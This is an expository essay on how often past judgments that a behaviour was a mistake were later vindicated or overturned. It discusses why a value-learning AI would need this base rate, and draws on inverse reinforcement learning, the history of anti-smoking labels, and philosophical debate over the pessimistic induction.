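# How often past judgments that a behaviour was a mistake were later vindicated or overturned

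## Why a machine that learns human values would want this record

A *mistake label*, as used here, is a widely shared judgment, at some time and place, that a behaviour is irrational, or harmful to the person who does it or to others. Later evidence supported some of these labels, such as the judgment that smoking is harmful, and overturned others, such as the classification of homosexuality as a mental disorder. The question is how often such labels turn out to be wrong overall.

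A *value learner* is an AI system that infers what people want from what they do and say. People often do things they do not want to do, so the system needs some way to tell mistakes from preferences. Shared human judgments about mistakes are an obvious source of evidence, but how far the system should rely on them depends on how often such judgments have later been vindicated or overturned.

### The smoker who wants to quit

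The standard technique for learning values from behaviour is inverse reinforcement learning. The machine watches someone act and infers a *reward function*, which gives each action in each situation a number for how much the person wants it. Most versions assume that people choose the best action available, apart from random mistakes. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, objected that human mistakes are not random, and gave the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could predict that person's behaviour very well and still be wrong about what they value.

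Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turned this worry into a general result. They split a person into a reward *R*, which is what the person wants, and a *planner* *p*, which is how the person gets from wants to actions, including every bias and lapse. The planner turns the reward into the person's *policy* π, the full list of what he or she does in every situation, so *p*(*R*) = π. Even a machine that already knows the whole policy cannot recover the reward from it, because for any reward there is a planner that produces the same policy. At the least, there is the trivial planner that ignores the reward and always outputs that policy.

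A man might smoke a pack a day and tell anyone who asks that he wants to quit. Both the smoking and the statement are behaviour, and at least three pairs of values and decision-making processes would produce them.

In the first pair, he is a rational smoker. He gets a reward of 1 for smoking and 0 for abstaining. He also gets 1 for saying he wants to quit and 0 for keeping quiet, perhaps because saying so pleases his family. His planner picks whatever earns the most reward.

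In the second pair, smoking has a negative reward for him and his planner is biased. Suppose a cigarette gives him 4 units of pleasure at once and does 10 units of harm to his health four periods later. Smoking it leaves him 6 units worse off. But his planner divides the value of anything *d* periods away by 1 + *d*, a simple case of the hyperbolic discounting that Evans and colleagues built into their model. With the cigarette in his hand, the pleasure counts as 4 and the harm as 10/5 = 2, so he smokes. When he considers a cigarette ten periods ahead, the pleasure counts as 4/11, about 0.36, and the harm as 10/15, about 0.67, so he sincerely says he wants to stop.

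In the third pair, he wants the opposite of everything he does. His reward is −1 for smoking and −1 for saying he wants to quit, and his planner reliably picks whatever scores lowest. This pair fits every observation as well as the other two, even though it sounds absurd.

A machine that tried to serve the man's reward would buy him cigarettes under the first pair and help him stop smoking under the second. Under the third it would also keep him from smoking, but it would try to stop him from eating breakfast and stepping out of the way of traffic too. Further observation cannot show which pair is right, because all three imply the same behaviour in every possible situation. No compromise between them is safe either. Armstrong and Mindermann used an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the machine does, its loss is at least half the worst possible loss under some reward function it cannot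 rule out.

### Why the simplest explanation does not settle it

A machine that prefers simple explanations still can't rule out the third pair as contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann show this using Kolmogorov complexity, which measures how simple a thing is by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Applying the planner to the reward recovers the behaviour in one short step, so no pair that fits the behaviour can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. Starting from the behaviour, a few lines of program are enough to specify the rational smoker, who scores 1 for whatever he does and 0 for anything else, and chooses the top score. A couple of minus signs turn him into the man who wants the opposite. Both pairs are therefore close to the minimum complexity, as is the pair in which he wants nothing and acts by rote.

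The biased non-smoker is probably more complex, because that pair has to specify how impatient he is and in which situations, and real biases are untidy. Armstrong and Mindermann gave the example of *anchoring bias*, in which an irrelevant number shifts the price people will pay for something. The effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. They offered this half of the argument as a conjecture, and it has a gap, because a complicated pair can still be the shortest way to generate complicated behaviour if the behaviour really does come from something like a biased planner working on a reward.

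The other half does not depend on the conjecture. Negating both the planner and the reward in the correct pair, whatever it is, produces another pair that fits the behaviour equally well, is barely longer, and recommends the opposite of everything the person wants. A strict preference for brevity might favour the original by a few symbols, but a margin that small depends on the choice of programming language.

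The machine therefore still needs a theory of which actions are errors. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued that this theory is the main part of the job, because it determines which human behaviour a machine keeps and which it discards. Greater accuracy doesn't provide such a theory, since a perfectly accurate model of the smoker, acting on his behalf, would buy a pack a day. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that a machine learning people's biases from data alongside their preferences isn't guaranteed to learn the right biases without some prior limit on the kinds of error people make.

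The difficulty carries over to current methods of training chatbots, which rely on people choosing the better of two answers. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) contains a proof for this setting. In its model, the log-odds that someone picks answer A over answer B equal the difference in reward, times the attention the person pays to that difference, plus a default pull towards one of the two. Suppose attention is 1 and people pick A 73% of the time, which is log-odds of about 1. A might be better by 1 unit with no default, or worse by 1 unit with a default of 2 in its favour. Both explanations predict the same choices, so neither a larger model nor more choices of the same kind can show which is correct. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) likewise describes the reward learned from human feedback as only partially identified.

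What a machine can infer about people's values from their behaviour depends on what it assumes about how they choose. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies people who are still learning to act well. If the machine assumes only that their average shortfall from the best choice fades over time, it can learn their favourite action in each situation but nothing general about how they rank the rest. If it assumes instead that they pick better actions more often, according to a fixed exponential formula, it can estimate their whole reward function and bound the error.

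### Regret, and then other people's judgments

Behaviour alone cannot show which choices are mistakes and which express preferences. To tell them apart, a machine needs a further premise, which Armstrong and Mindermann called a *normative assumption*. Armstrong's first candidate was regret. In the essay *Normative assumptions*, he treated feelings such as "I shouldn't have done that" as one of the main reasons people think they want particular things, usually the opposite of what they regret.

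Assuming that expressed regret is accurate rules out the rational smoker, because the man says he wishes he had not smoked, so his reward must favour abstaining. It does not rule out the third pair, in which he wants the opposite of everything he does, because that reward favours abstaining too. Ruling out that pair requires trusting expressions of satisfaction as well. He says he enjoyed his breakfast, but the third pair implies that he did not want it.

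Regret is unreliable evidence that a behaviour was a mistake, though. People voice it out of politeness, and some people regret nearly everything. Someone may also come to feel ashamed of a harmless habit because all their neighbours call it shameful, and their regret is then not independent evidence. As Armstrong noted, asking people to mark which statements are sincere does not solve this, because the marks are also human statements, subject to the same biases.

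He next proposed using the neighbours' judgments openly. *Humans interpreting humans* assumes that one person's model of another's preferences and rationality is informative about that other person. The approach is attractive because such models widely agree. In an example from *Three anchorings*, almost everyone calls it a bias if people pay more for chocolates because they have just been thinking of a high number, and a preference if they pay more because the chocolates taste better. Opinions divide if they pay less because the seller was rude.

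Researchers already use agreement with human judgment to test programs that infer what people want. Evans and colleagues showed 120 people a map of a walker who had chosen a vegetarian café on earlier trips. This time the walker set out towards the café but passed a donut shop and went in. People rated temptation highest among several explanations, in line with the researchers' algorithm. The algorithm could also assign a probability of 0.59 to a walker preferring the café, even when that walker had chosen donuts on two trips out of three. The study is good evidence that a program can reproduce what people think about a simple lapse. The researchers assumed that people are good judges of such lapses, which is reasonable for a choice like this one.

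Relying on people's shared judgments is less safe for other behaviours. Armstrong and Mindermann cited studies in which Americans and Indians explained the same conduct in systematically different ways, and one in which people disagreed about the rational answer to a betting puzzle and sometimes switched sides after hearing an argument. A whole society can also agree and be wrong. Psychiatrists once classed homosexuality as a disorder, and many other people shared that view.

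### Why the proposal needs a number

A machine can treat a mistake label as evidence about what people want, but evidence has an error rate. The machine could avoid this problem by treating shared judgments as the *definition* of what people want. A widely shared label could then never be wrong, and no reliability figure would be needed or possible. But that approach seems to have a serious drawback, since it commits the machine to whatever a society happens to believe when the machine is trained.

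Suppose, for illustration, that a society labels 100 behaviours as mistakes and 20 of those labels are wrong. A machine that assumes only 1 is wrong will probably act on all 100. In 20 cases it will work against what people want, and it will give their protests little weight because people who really are mistaken protest too. A machine that assumes 60 are wrong will tend to ignore the labels and infer that people want whatever they choose. It will then help people continue 80 behaviours that are bad for them or for others, such as smoking.

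A machine that trusts these labels too much does further harm if many people use it. *ProgressGym* (2024), which trains language models on eight centuries of historical text, starts from the concern that systems trained on present-day preferences absorb present-day moral blind spots and may then entrench them across a society. A label is usually overturned because some people kept disputing it, and a machine that discounts the dispute makes the label harder to overturn.

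Developers already make choices of this kind without a figure for how often such judgments are wrong. Anthropic, an AI company, trains its Claude models on a document it calls a constitution. *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* (Nolan, 2026) covered a new version in January 2026. Anthropic wrote that, to serve people's long-term wellbeing, Claude can draw on "humanity's accumulated wisdom" about being a good presence in someone's life. In the same passage, Anthropic describes "enabling unhealthy patterns" as corrosive, and paternalism and moralizing as disrespectful. Calling a pattern unhealthy labels it a mistake, and the warning against paternalism discourages using that label too freely. How to balance the two depends partly on how often such labels are wrong. The past record therefore bears on how much *deference*, or acting on a shared judgment without checking it independently,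 is wise.

### Base rates and denominators

This number is a *base rate*, the share of a defined group of labels that later evidence or argument overturned. One can use it to estimate how likely a particular label is to be overturned before knowing anything else about it. A doctor likewise uses the rate of a disease among patients of a certain age to estimate how likely a patient of that age is to have it before examining them.

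A base rate needs a *denominator*, which here is the full set of labels, overturned or not. Ten famous overturned labels would be a very poor record out of twelve and an excellent one out of a thousand, and the ten cases alone can't show which is true. Labels that nobody re-examined complicate the count. If 20 labels in a group of 100 were overturned, 50 held up and 30 were never re-examined, the rate is 20% of the whole group and about 29% of the settled cases. It could be as high as 50% if all 30 unexamined labels are wrong.

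A European Environment Agency review covered 88 cases in which critics had alleged that a government regulated a hazard that later proved unreal or minor, and found that only four were regulatory false alarms of that kind. That fraction, under 5%, is easy to misread. It measures how often the critics were right. To find the share of all precautionary regulations that proved unnecessary, one would also have to count the regulations that no critic attacked.

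No one appears to have published a direct tally that lists past judgments that a behaviour was a mistake, chosen by a stated rule, and sorts them into vindicated, overturned and unresolved. The available figures come from related records. Allan Mazur went back to 31 health warnings from the 1950s and 1960s, on subjects from fluoridation to birth control pills, and checked which had proved true. Other researchers have tested established medical claims in new trials, followed patients to see whether a diagnosis lasted, or re-examined criminal convictions. These records cover different kinds of judgment. A warning about DDT concerns a chemical and need not imply that anyone is behaving irrationally. A conviction records a finding that a particular person did something, which is a separate question from whether doing it was a mistake.

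## What it means for a mistake label to be vindicated or overturned

Counting overturned labels requires a rule for when a label has been overturned. At least four rules are in use, and they often give different results for the same label.

The *survival test* is the easiest to apply. A label passes it if laws, doctors or customs still discourage the behaviour. It passes the *consensus test* if informed people today agree that the behaviour is a mistake. It passes the *claim test* if later evidence confirmed the specific harm or error that people alleged, such as damage to the lungs. It passes the *informed-agreement test* if the people who behaved that way would agree, once they knew the relevant facts, that the behaviour failed their own aims.

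Only the informed-agreement test answers the value learner's question. For the man who smokes a pack a day and says he wants to quit, a smoking ban is evidence of what lawmakers want, and a medical consensus is evidence of what doctors think. Confirming that smoking causes cancer is more relevant, since he probably cares about cancer. But the claim that mountaineering kills people also passes the claim test easily, and many climbers who know the odds still go back. A machine that hid their ropes would be working against them.

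Philosophers have tried to define this idea precisely. Loeb (1995) quotes Peter Railton's version, in which a person's good is what he would want himself to want if he were "fully and vividly informed" and made no errors of reasoning. The double "want" matters because a fully informed smoker has no use for a leaflet on lung cancer, but might want his actual, uninformed self to read one. Richard Brandt's version counts a desire as rational if it would survive "maximal criticism and correction by facts and logic".

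Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that the whole approach is unworkable. According to Murphy's (1999) summary of the objection, full information removes limitations that partly enable people to value things as they do. Murphy also reports Connie Rosati's worry that an idealized self's wishes may have no authority over the real person. Both objections target the theory that a person's good consists of informed preferences. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* separates that theory from a weaker one, on which preferences are only evidence of what is good for someone. The weaker theory is probably enough for a value learner, which needs to determine whether a smoker who had seen the cancer figures and had time to think about them would still call smoking a good choice.

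The test has a gap when a behaviour harms other people, because a successful thief, for example, might never agree that stealing was a mistake. For such labels, the victims' informed views also matter.

### Smoking under the four tests

Smoking is the usual example of a behaviour whose mistake label was later vindicated, and its history is long enough to show how much that conclusion depends on the test used for vindication.

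In 1604 James I, in *A Counterblaste to Tobacco*, told his English subjects to stop smoking. Much of his case came from the medicine of the four humours, which treated health as a balance of hot, cold, wet and dry. He took tobacco's hateful smell as proof that it harmed the brain. He called smoking a sin, a form of lust and a branch of drunkenness, and he scorned the "Indians" who had smoked first. But he also called it "dangerous to the Lungs" and mentioned an oily soot found inside some heavy smokers when their bodies were opened after death. He described users who could no more stop than an old drunkard could stay sober. He sometimes reasoned well, too, as when he wrote that a sick man who smokes at the height of his illness and then recovers will credit the tobacco, though the illness would have passed anyway.

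James stopped basing policy on the label during his reign. According to the US Surgeon General's *A Historical Review of Efforts to Reduce Smoking in the United States* (2000), he later set his objections aside and looked for ways for the crown to profit from the tobacco trade.

American campaigners revived the label in the nineteenth century and applied it to cigarettes. They blamed tobacco for ailments from insanity to cancer. John Harvey Kellogg, who ran a sanitarium, called it a principal cause of heart disease and said it damaged judgment and morals. The Woman's Christian Temperance Union blamed it for paralysis and especially for loss of sight. One writer warned in 1912 that users would move on to alcohol and then morphine. Some people believed that cigarettes made smokers homicidal. Atlas Obscura's *Being a 'Cigarette Fiend' Was a Legitimate Defense for Murder* describes a man who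 shot his father in 1899, and whose friends said that too many cigarettes had "unbalanced his mind". *When and Why the Anti-Smoking Movement Began*, from the Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society, reports that Lucy Page Gaston, who founded the Anti-Cigarette League, also spoke at a eugenics conference.

By 1901 eleven states had some general law against cigarettes. Between 1909 and 1927 the states that had banned them repealed their bans, and new evidence had very little to do with it. The army had put cigarettes in soldiers' rations during the First World War, and supporters of repeal in Kansas argued that what was good enough for the trenches in France was good enough at home. By the 1930s most physicians held that moderate smoking was harmless.

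An *adjudicator* is the person or panel who decides whether a past label was right. In 1935, an adjudicator using the survival test would have found the campaigners' label mostly overturned, although nearly every state still banned sales to children. The consensus test would also have overturned it. Under the claim test, the adjudicator could not have ruled on lung cancer, because nobody yet knew the answer.

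That changed in 1950, when Doll and Hill published *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung*. It reported a *case-control study*, which compares people who have a disease with similar people who don't. Interviewers questioned 709 lung cancer patients from twenty London hospitals and 709 patients with other diseases, matched by sex, age group and, in most cases, hospital. Only 2 of the 649 men with lung cancer were non-smokers, compared with 27 of the 649 men in the comparison group. The odds of having smoked were therefore about 14 times as high among the men with cancer.

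Doll and Hill then looked for other explanations of their result. Interviewers might have recorded more smoking for patients they thought had lung cancer. But they had wrongly believed that 209 other patients had the disease, and those patients' recorded habits matched those of everyone else without it. Cancer could not have caused the smoking, because the smoking came first. Doll and Hill could think of no common cause that would produce the habit and then, 20 to 50 years later, the disease. Although patients who said they inhaled seemed to be at no greater risk than those who said they didn't, Doll and Hill concluded that smoking was an important cause. A large American study by Wynder and Graham supported that conclusion the same year. Other scientists were slow to agree, and *When truth is unwelcome* (Thun, 2005) quotes Doll's surprise at their "great reluctance".

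By 1964 there was far more evidence. The Surgeon General appointed a committee of ten, accepting only people who had taken no previous stand on tobacco, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The 1964 Report on Smoking and Health*. The committee's *Summaries and Conclusions* (1964) drew on seven studies that had followed 1,123,000 men. Cigarette smokers died at about 1.7 times the rate of non-smokers, and of lung cancer at 10.8 times the rate. The committee concluded that cigarettes cause lung cancer in men and are the most important cause of chronic bronchitis in the United States.

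The committee found less support for other old claims. It considered the link with heart disease unproven, but thought it prudent to assume that smoking was a cause. It found no established link with stomach cancer, and only clinical impressions to support the claim about dim eyesight. It also called the tobacco habit "an habituation rather than an addiction", contradicting James I's remark about the old drunkard. The Surgeon General's history of 2000 treats nicotine addiction as a fact. An adjudicator would therefore have scored the addiction claim differently in 1964 and in 2000, partly because experts had disagreed about what "addiction" meant.

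Today the label easily passes the survival test. The UK Government's *Tobacco and Vapes Bill becomes law* (2026) explains that an Act of April 2026 bans the sale of tobacco in Britain to anyone born on or after 1 January 2009. The label also passes the consensus test. Both tests give James I and the American campaigners full credit, because they assess only the conclusion that people should not smoke. The claim test credits only some of the claims, because the campaigners were right about cancer but there is no good evidence for the claims about murder and morphine.

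James I deserves less credit than he seems to. He was attacking pipes, and cigarettes did not appear until some two centuries later. On the committee's figures, pipe smokers died at rates little if at all higher than non-smokers, although pipes did seem to cause lip cancer. He was right partly for the wrong reasons and partly about cigarettes, which he had never seen. This doesn't affect a simple count of correct conclusions, but it matters a great deal to anyone deciding whether to trust the next label from the same source, because someone who condemns things by their smell will sometimes be right by luck.

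### What smokers say about their own choice

The 1964 committee wrote that smoking had benefits, mainly for mental health, but that it knew of no way to measure them and found "no basis" for weighing them against the hazards. It did not try to decide whether smoking was a mistake by the smoker's own standards.

Surveys of regret come closer. *Regretting Ever Starting to Smoke* (Nayak, Pechacek and colleagues, 2017) analysed a 2014 survey that asked 1,331 American smokers whether they would start smoking if they had it to do over. About 71.5% said no, 21% didn't know and 8% said yes. *The near-universal experience of regret among smokers in four countries* (2004) found regret among about 90% of smokers in Canada, the United States, Britain and Australia. Much of the gap may come from the wording, since the 2014 survey offered "don't know" as one of three answers. Without the people who chose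 it, the 2014 figure is also about 90%.

Regret was also more common among smokers who saw more risk in smoking. This fits the idea that informed smokers would agree that smoking is a mistake, but the survey can't show whether they saw the risk before they felt regret or after.

In the four-country survey, smokers were more likely to express regret if they believed that smoking was not socially acceptable, so some of the regret may come from the label itself. Other biases would make the surveys understate regret. Smokers tend to play down the dangers to feel better about carrying on, and both surveys covered people who still smoked, so they missed those who had quit and those who had died from smoking.

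Smoking still passes fairly comfortably, because it is hard to explain away a result in which only 8% would choose it again. Very few other labels have comparable evidence, and for most historical ones it is too late to collect it, because the people concerned, such as the pipe smokers of 1604, are dead. Historical tallies therefore have to use the result of the claim test or the consensus test as a rough stand-in for what informed people would say.

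### What to count

Washington State banned cigarettes in 1893, repealed the ban in 1895, banned them again in 1907 and repealed that ban in 1911, according to the list of state laws in *Antismoking Movement Before 1950*. This history could count as one mistake label that was eventually vindicated, or as two that were overturned. Counting by behaviour gives a single entry for smoking, while counting by claim gives separate entries for cancer, insanity, blindness and the other harms attributed to it. A third option is to count each claim once for each society and period in which people believed it, so that "cigarettes cause insanity, as Americans believed around 1900" is one entry.

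The third option seems best because evidence confirms or refutes claims, and whether a claim is true can depend on where and when people made it, as the difference between pipes and cigarettes shows. Its drawback is that entries about the same behaviour are not independent. If a dozen states copied one another's cigarette laws, those laws are not a dozen separate tests of human judgment. A tally should therefore also include the number of different behaviours it covers.

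Partial reversals are easier to handle with this unit. A label that bundles several claims can be split, and each claim gets its own verdict. Sometimes a single claim holds only for some people or some doses. The 1964 committee found that men who smoked fewer than five cigars a day died at about the same rate as non-smokers. On that evidence, "all smoking shortens life" would count as overturned. "Heavy cigarette smoking shortens life" would count as vindicated if people at the time had actually made that narrower claim. If the original claim was too vague to tell, it is fairest to calculate the rate both ways.

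Some labels are neither vindicated nor overturned and need their own column, headed *unresolved*. It includes labels that nobody re-examined, labels that faded from use and labels still in dispute. The claim that cigarettes cause cancer would have been unresolved in 1935. Such cases are common in related records. Hansen and Tickner's review of alleged false alarms for the European Environment Agency, *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, puts about a third of its cases under the heading "the jury is still out". Dropping unresolved cases amounts to assuming that they would split the same way as the settled ones. There is little reason to expect that, since people tend to stop studying a habit once they stop arguing about it.

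An invented example shows how much these choices matter. Two countries, North and South, have each condemned chewing a plant called redroot, bathing at night, marrying outside one's trade and gambling at dice. Each country made two claims about redroot and one about each of the other behaviours, which makes ten labels in total.

| Invented label | Still in force? | Consensus agrees? | Claim confirmed? | Informed people agree? |
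|---|---|---|---|---|
| North: redroot rots the gums | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| South: redroot rots the gums | yes | yes | yes | unknown |
| North: redroot causes madness | yes | yes | no | yes |
| South: redroot causes madness | yes | yes | no | unknown |
| North: night bathing causes fever | no | no | no | no |
| South: night bathing causes fever | yes | no | no | unknown |
| North: marrying out brings poverty | no | no | yes | no |
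| South: marrying out brings poverty | yes | no | no | no |
| North: dicing leads to debt | yes | yes | yes | unknown |
| South: dicing leads to debt | no | yes | yes | unknown |
| Share overturned | 30% | 40% | 50% | 30% of all, 60% of settled |

In the row on marriage in the North, couples who married outside their trade did end up poorer, as claimed, perhaps because the guilds shut them out. But they would do it again, so their choice was not a mistake.

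The rate also depends on the unit counted, even if everyone uses the claim test. If we ignore the border, there are five claims. Two failed in both countries and one failed only in the South, so the rate is 40% or 60%, depending on whether the split claim counts as failed. If we count behaviours instead, there are four. Night bathing is the only one for which every claim failed, which gives a rate of 25%, but at least one claim failed for three of the four, which gives 75%. The same invented history supports all of these figures, so a published rate means little without its definition and unit.

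### Judging the past by the present

Even a careful claim test tends to turn into a consensus test, because someone has to decide whether the evidence confirmed the claim. Hansen and Tickner counted a case as a false alarm only if scientists and regulators generally accepted the evidence of no harm. They looked first to international bodies such as the World Health Organization, then to national agencies, and to journal articles only if neither had reviewed the question. This procedure is sensible, but it compares past consensus with present consensus, so the value learner can't use it to find out whether shared judgments are reliable without assuming that today's are.

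The adjudicator's mistakes can distort the rate in two ways. If people condemned a harmless habit in 1600 and still condemn it, a tally will count the false label as vindicated. If today's experts are wrong about something their predecessors got right, the tally will count a correct label as overturned, as would have happened with smoking in 1935. The rate can be corrected for these mistakes, but only if we know how often the adjudicator is wrong, which is close to what the tally was supposed to measure.

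The best reason to trust a later judgment over an earlier one is that later judges often have evidence the earlier ones lacked. In the 1930s, doctors who wondered about cigarettes could judge by their colleagues, and one physician wrote in 1937 that many doctors he knew smoked 20 or 30 a day and were "as healthy as the proverbial trout". But lung cancer takes decades to appear, so his colleagues' current health was bound to mislead him. The US Surgeon General's 1964 committee had 29 studies comparing the smoking histories of lung cancer patients with those of other people, and all but one found more cigarette smokers among the patients. The committee could also explain why the earlier doctors had gone wrong, while those doctors had no comparable explanation of why the committee would be wrong. Doll and Hill found 2 non-smokers among the men with lung cancer and 27 among an equal number of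 men without it. Those figures don't depend on anyone's opinion of smokers, and a sceptic could repeat the count.

This reply seems right for claims about physical harm, but it depends on the evidence, not just on which judgment came later. The judges of 1935 came a generation after the anti-cigarette campaigners and were further from the truth about cancer, partly because years of cigarette advertising had shaped what people considered common sense.

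The reply fails when people's values changed without new evidence prompting it. In the 1920s many Americans objected to women smoking because they thought it immoral and unfeminine. Few adjudicators today would uphold that label, but no one refuted it with a study. Attitudes to women's equality shifted, more women took up smoking, and the cigarette companies, cautious at first, began to advertise to them. Someone from 1910 could call the modern view the mistake, and counting patients in London hospitals would not settle the disagreement. Asking the women themselves helps only a little, because the same shift in attitudes changed what they wanted.

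People can sometimes overturn a mistake label by argument when evidence can't settle the matter, for instance by showing that a behaviour was condemned in women but excused in men. The label can fairly be called overturned if such an argument persuaded people, but it is unresolved if the old view simply went out of fashion, even if hardly anyone now would want that view back.

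## Inferring an error rate from lists of famous mistakes

Even with a rule for when a judgment counts as overturned, someone has to choose which judgments to examine. The quickest way is to list the ones that come to mind. Almost anyone would include the classification of homosexuality as a disorder, and many would add the old warnings about masturbation and left-handedness. A dozen such cases can feel like strong evidence that many of today's judgments are wrong too.

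Philosophers of science have argued for decades over the same inference applied to scientific theories. *Tracking Track Records* (Lipton, 2000) treats methods of reasoning like instruments or informants, which people routinely assess by how often they have been right. But a list of failures doesn't show how often a method has been right, because it leaves out the successes.

### The pessimistic induction

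Tolstoy made the argument in 1893, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science*. He predicted that later generations would view some of the science of his day as his contemporaries viewed medieval scholasticism. Philosophers now call this argument the *pessimistic induction*, and they usually start from Laudan's *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (1981), which attacks scientific realism, roughly the view that successful theories are at least approximately true.

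Laudan listed twelve theories that had worked well in their day but relied on things that, as far as we know, never existed. These things included phlogiston, which chemists thought burning objects released; caloric, a fluid that physicists identified with heat; and the four humours, which James I relied on in his case against tobacco. Laudan said he could extend the list "ad nauseam". He guessed that for every successful past theory whose central objects turned out to be real, there were half a dozen whose objects did not. That would be a failure rate of six in seven, or about 86%.

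The argument that others built on this list has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Most theories that scientists accepted in the past were false.
2. Present theories resemble past ones in whatever made the past ones likely to be false.
3. So most present theories are probably false.

The second premise often goes unstated. The first has a different problem, because we call phlogiston a mistake on the authority of modern chemistry, which we should distrust if the conclusion is true. Ruhmkorff, in *Global and Local Pessimistic Meta-Inductions*, describes the usual repair, which is to assume for the sake of argument that most present theories are true. Past theories conflict with them, so most past theories were false. By induction, most present theories are also false, which contradicts the assumption. Ruhmkorff thinks even this version undermines itself, because it relies on induction, one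 of the scientific methods whose results we should doubt if the argument is right.

A pessimist about mistake labels could argue in the same way. If today's judgments are right, then many past judgments were wrong, and today's judges are much the same kind of people, so many of their judgments may be wrong too. The strength of this argument depends on what share of past judgments were wrong. Laudan conceded that a proper test would need an extensive search of the historical record, which he did not attempt, and he introduced his ratio with "I daresay".

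### Objections to arguing from the list

Laudan chose his twelve theories because they had failed. Mizrahi points out in *Historical Inductions* that a sample is random only if every member of the population has the same chance of being included. Theories that had held up had no chance of being included in Laudan's. Mizrahi makes the same complaint about Peter Vickers's later list of twenty successful but false theories. Mizrahi compares the method to questioning the link between smoking and lung cancer by naming a few smokers who never fell ill.

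Laudan's list is also old. Ludwig Fahrbach estimated that the volume of scientific work doubles every 15 to 20 years, which would put the theories on the list in the first 5% of all science ever done. Seungbae Park argued similarly that twentieth-century theories far outnumber earlier ones and have mostly survived. K. Brad Wray replied that someone in 1950, or in 1890, could have said the same about the theories of the previous sixty years, many of which later fell. Wray's reply seems right, though it assumes that scientists in 1890 were at least as close to the truth as scientists today. Both points apply to labels. The volume of printed health advice has presumably grown enormously, so a count of all labels would consist mostly of recent ones that nobody has had time to overturn.

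Marc Lange objected in 2002 that a few fast-changing fields can supply most of the failures. Suppose a society has labels on 20 subjects. It has kept the same label on 19 of them for two centuries, but on the other, how to feed infants, experts have changed their minds 20 times about which practice is a mistake. Of the 40 labels the society has held, 20 (50%) were overturned. But only one of the 20 current labels is about infant feeding, so the 50% rate is not a good reason to distrust the other 19.

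Peter Lewis objected in 2001, on base-rate grounds, that a long list of successful but false theories may show only that true theories were once rare. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's illustration, 1 theory in 50 is true, every true theory succeeds, and 5% of false theories succeed by luck. Out of 1,000 theories, 20 are true and succeed, and 49 of the 980 false ones also succeed. So 71% of successful theories are false, even though success is a good test that excludes 95% of false theories. If half of the 1,000 were true, the same test would pass 500 true theories and 25 false ones, and under 5% of the successful theories would be false.

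This objection is weaker when applied to mistake labels. Lewis was defending success as a sign of truth, whereas a value learner mainly needs to know what share of labels are wrong, whatever the cause. But his point still limits how well that share in one period predicts the share in another. A society might condemn every harmful habit and also, by error, 5% of harmless ones. If 2% of the habits it considers are harmful, 71% of its labels will be wrong, and if half are harmful, under 5% will be, even though its judgment is equally good in both cases. People probably identify the most obvious dangers first, so a smaller share of the habits they judge later may be harmful.

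Magnus and Callender (2004) argued in *Realist Ennui and the Base Rate Fallacy* that both sides of the debate over scientific realism neglect base rates. They said the main argument for realism, that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were false, ignores how common true theories are. They doubted that anyone could find that base rate, because nobody can count or fairly sample all the theories that scientists have considered.

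Not everyone accepts these objections. Henderson (2017), in *The no miracles argument and the base rate fallacy*, defended realism against the base-rate complaint, arguing that it wrongly treats a theory as a random draw from a population. Saatsi (2005), in *Pessimistic induction and two fallacies*, defended the pessimists against Lewis and Lange, arguing that both had lost sight of the argument's basic aim. If that aim is to break the link between success and truth, a few good counterexamples may be enough, without any counting. But a value learner needs an error rate, so it can't use that version of the argument.

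Ruhmkorff adds that theories about the same thing compete, so the failure of one can raise the chances of the rest. If the first five suspects have alibis, Poirot becomes more suspicious of the sixth rather than concluding that nobody committed the murder. The exception is when the culprit may not be among the suspects. Ruhmkorff models this with an urn of 100 balls, one of them red, and a 10% chance that the red ball leaked out before the draw began. After 50 white balls, the chance that the red one is missing is only 18%, but after 99 it is 92%.

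A specific mistake label is usually either right or wrong. Night bathing, for example, either causes fever or doesn't, so a sound refutation of the label settles the question. Past errors about a habit are therefore a poor reason to distrust the present view of that habit, if the present view rests on the refutation. They are at most a reason to distrust labels on other habits that no one has tested.

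### A random sample from the wrong books

Mizrahi (2012), in *The Pessimistic Induction*, tried to replace the hand-picked list with a random one. He searched Oxford Reference Online for the word "theory" in dictionaries of biology, chemistry and physics and in *The Oxford Companion to the History of Modern Science*. He found 124 instances and used a random number generator to draw 40. Of those, he classed 15% as abandoned, about 12% as debated and the rest as accepted. Even if every debated theory is false, the failure rate is only about 27%, well below Laudan's six in seven.

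With a sample of only forty, a finding of 15% is consistent with a true share of about 7% to 29%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The choice of books matters more. Three of the four are reference works on present-day science, whose editors have little reason to include long-abandoned theories. Ruhmkorff makes this criticism, as does the blog post *A few thoughts on Moti Mizrahi's "The Pessimistic Induction"* (2015), which also welcomes the attempt to collect data.

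The effect could be large. If 64 of every 100 past theories had been abandoned, and the editors of such books included abandoned theories a tenth as often as accepted ones, the books would contain about 6 abandoned theories for every 36 accepted ones. Roughly 15% of the theories in a random draw from the books would then be abandoned ones. Mizrahi's result is therefore compatible with most past theories having been abandoned. Nobody knows whether a tenth is the right figure, and the draw can't be used to estimate it because it sampled only theories that were already in the books.

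Mizrahi repeated the exercise on a larger scale in *The History of Science as a Graveyard of Theories*. He searched the chemistry and physics dictionaries and the historical companion for "theory", "entity" and "posit", and found 1,046 entries. In a random sample of 40, he counted 32 as accepted, 3 as abandoned and 5 as debated. He rightly noted that the dictionaries include discarded ideas such as caloric and phlogiston, but their inclusion doesn't show how many others the editors left out.

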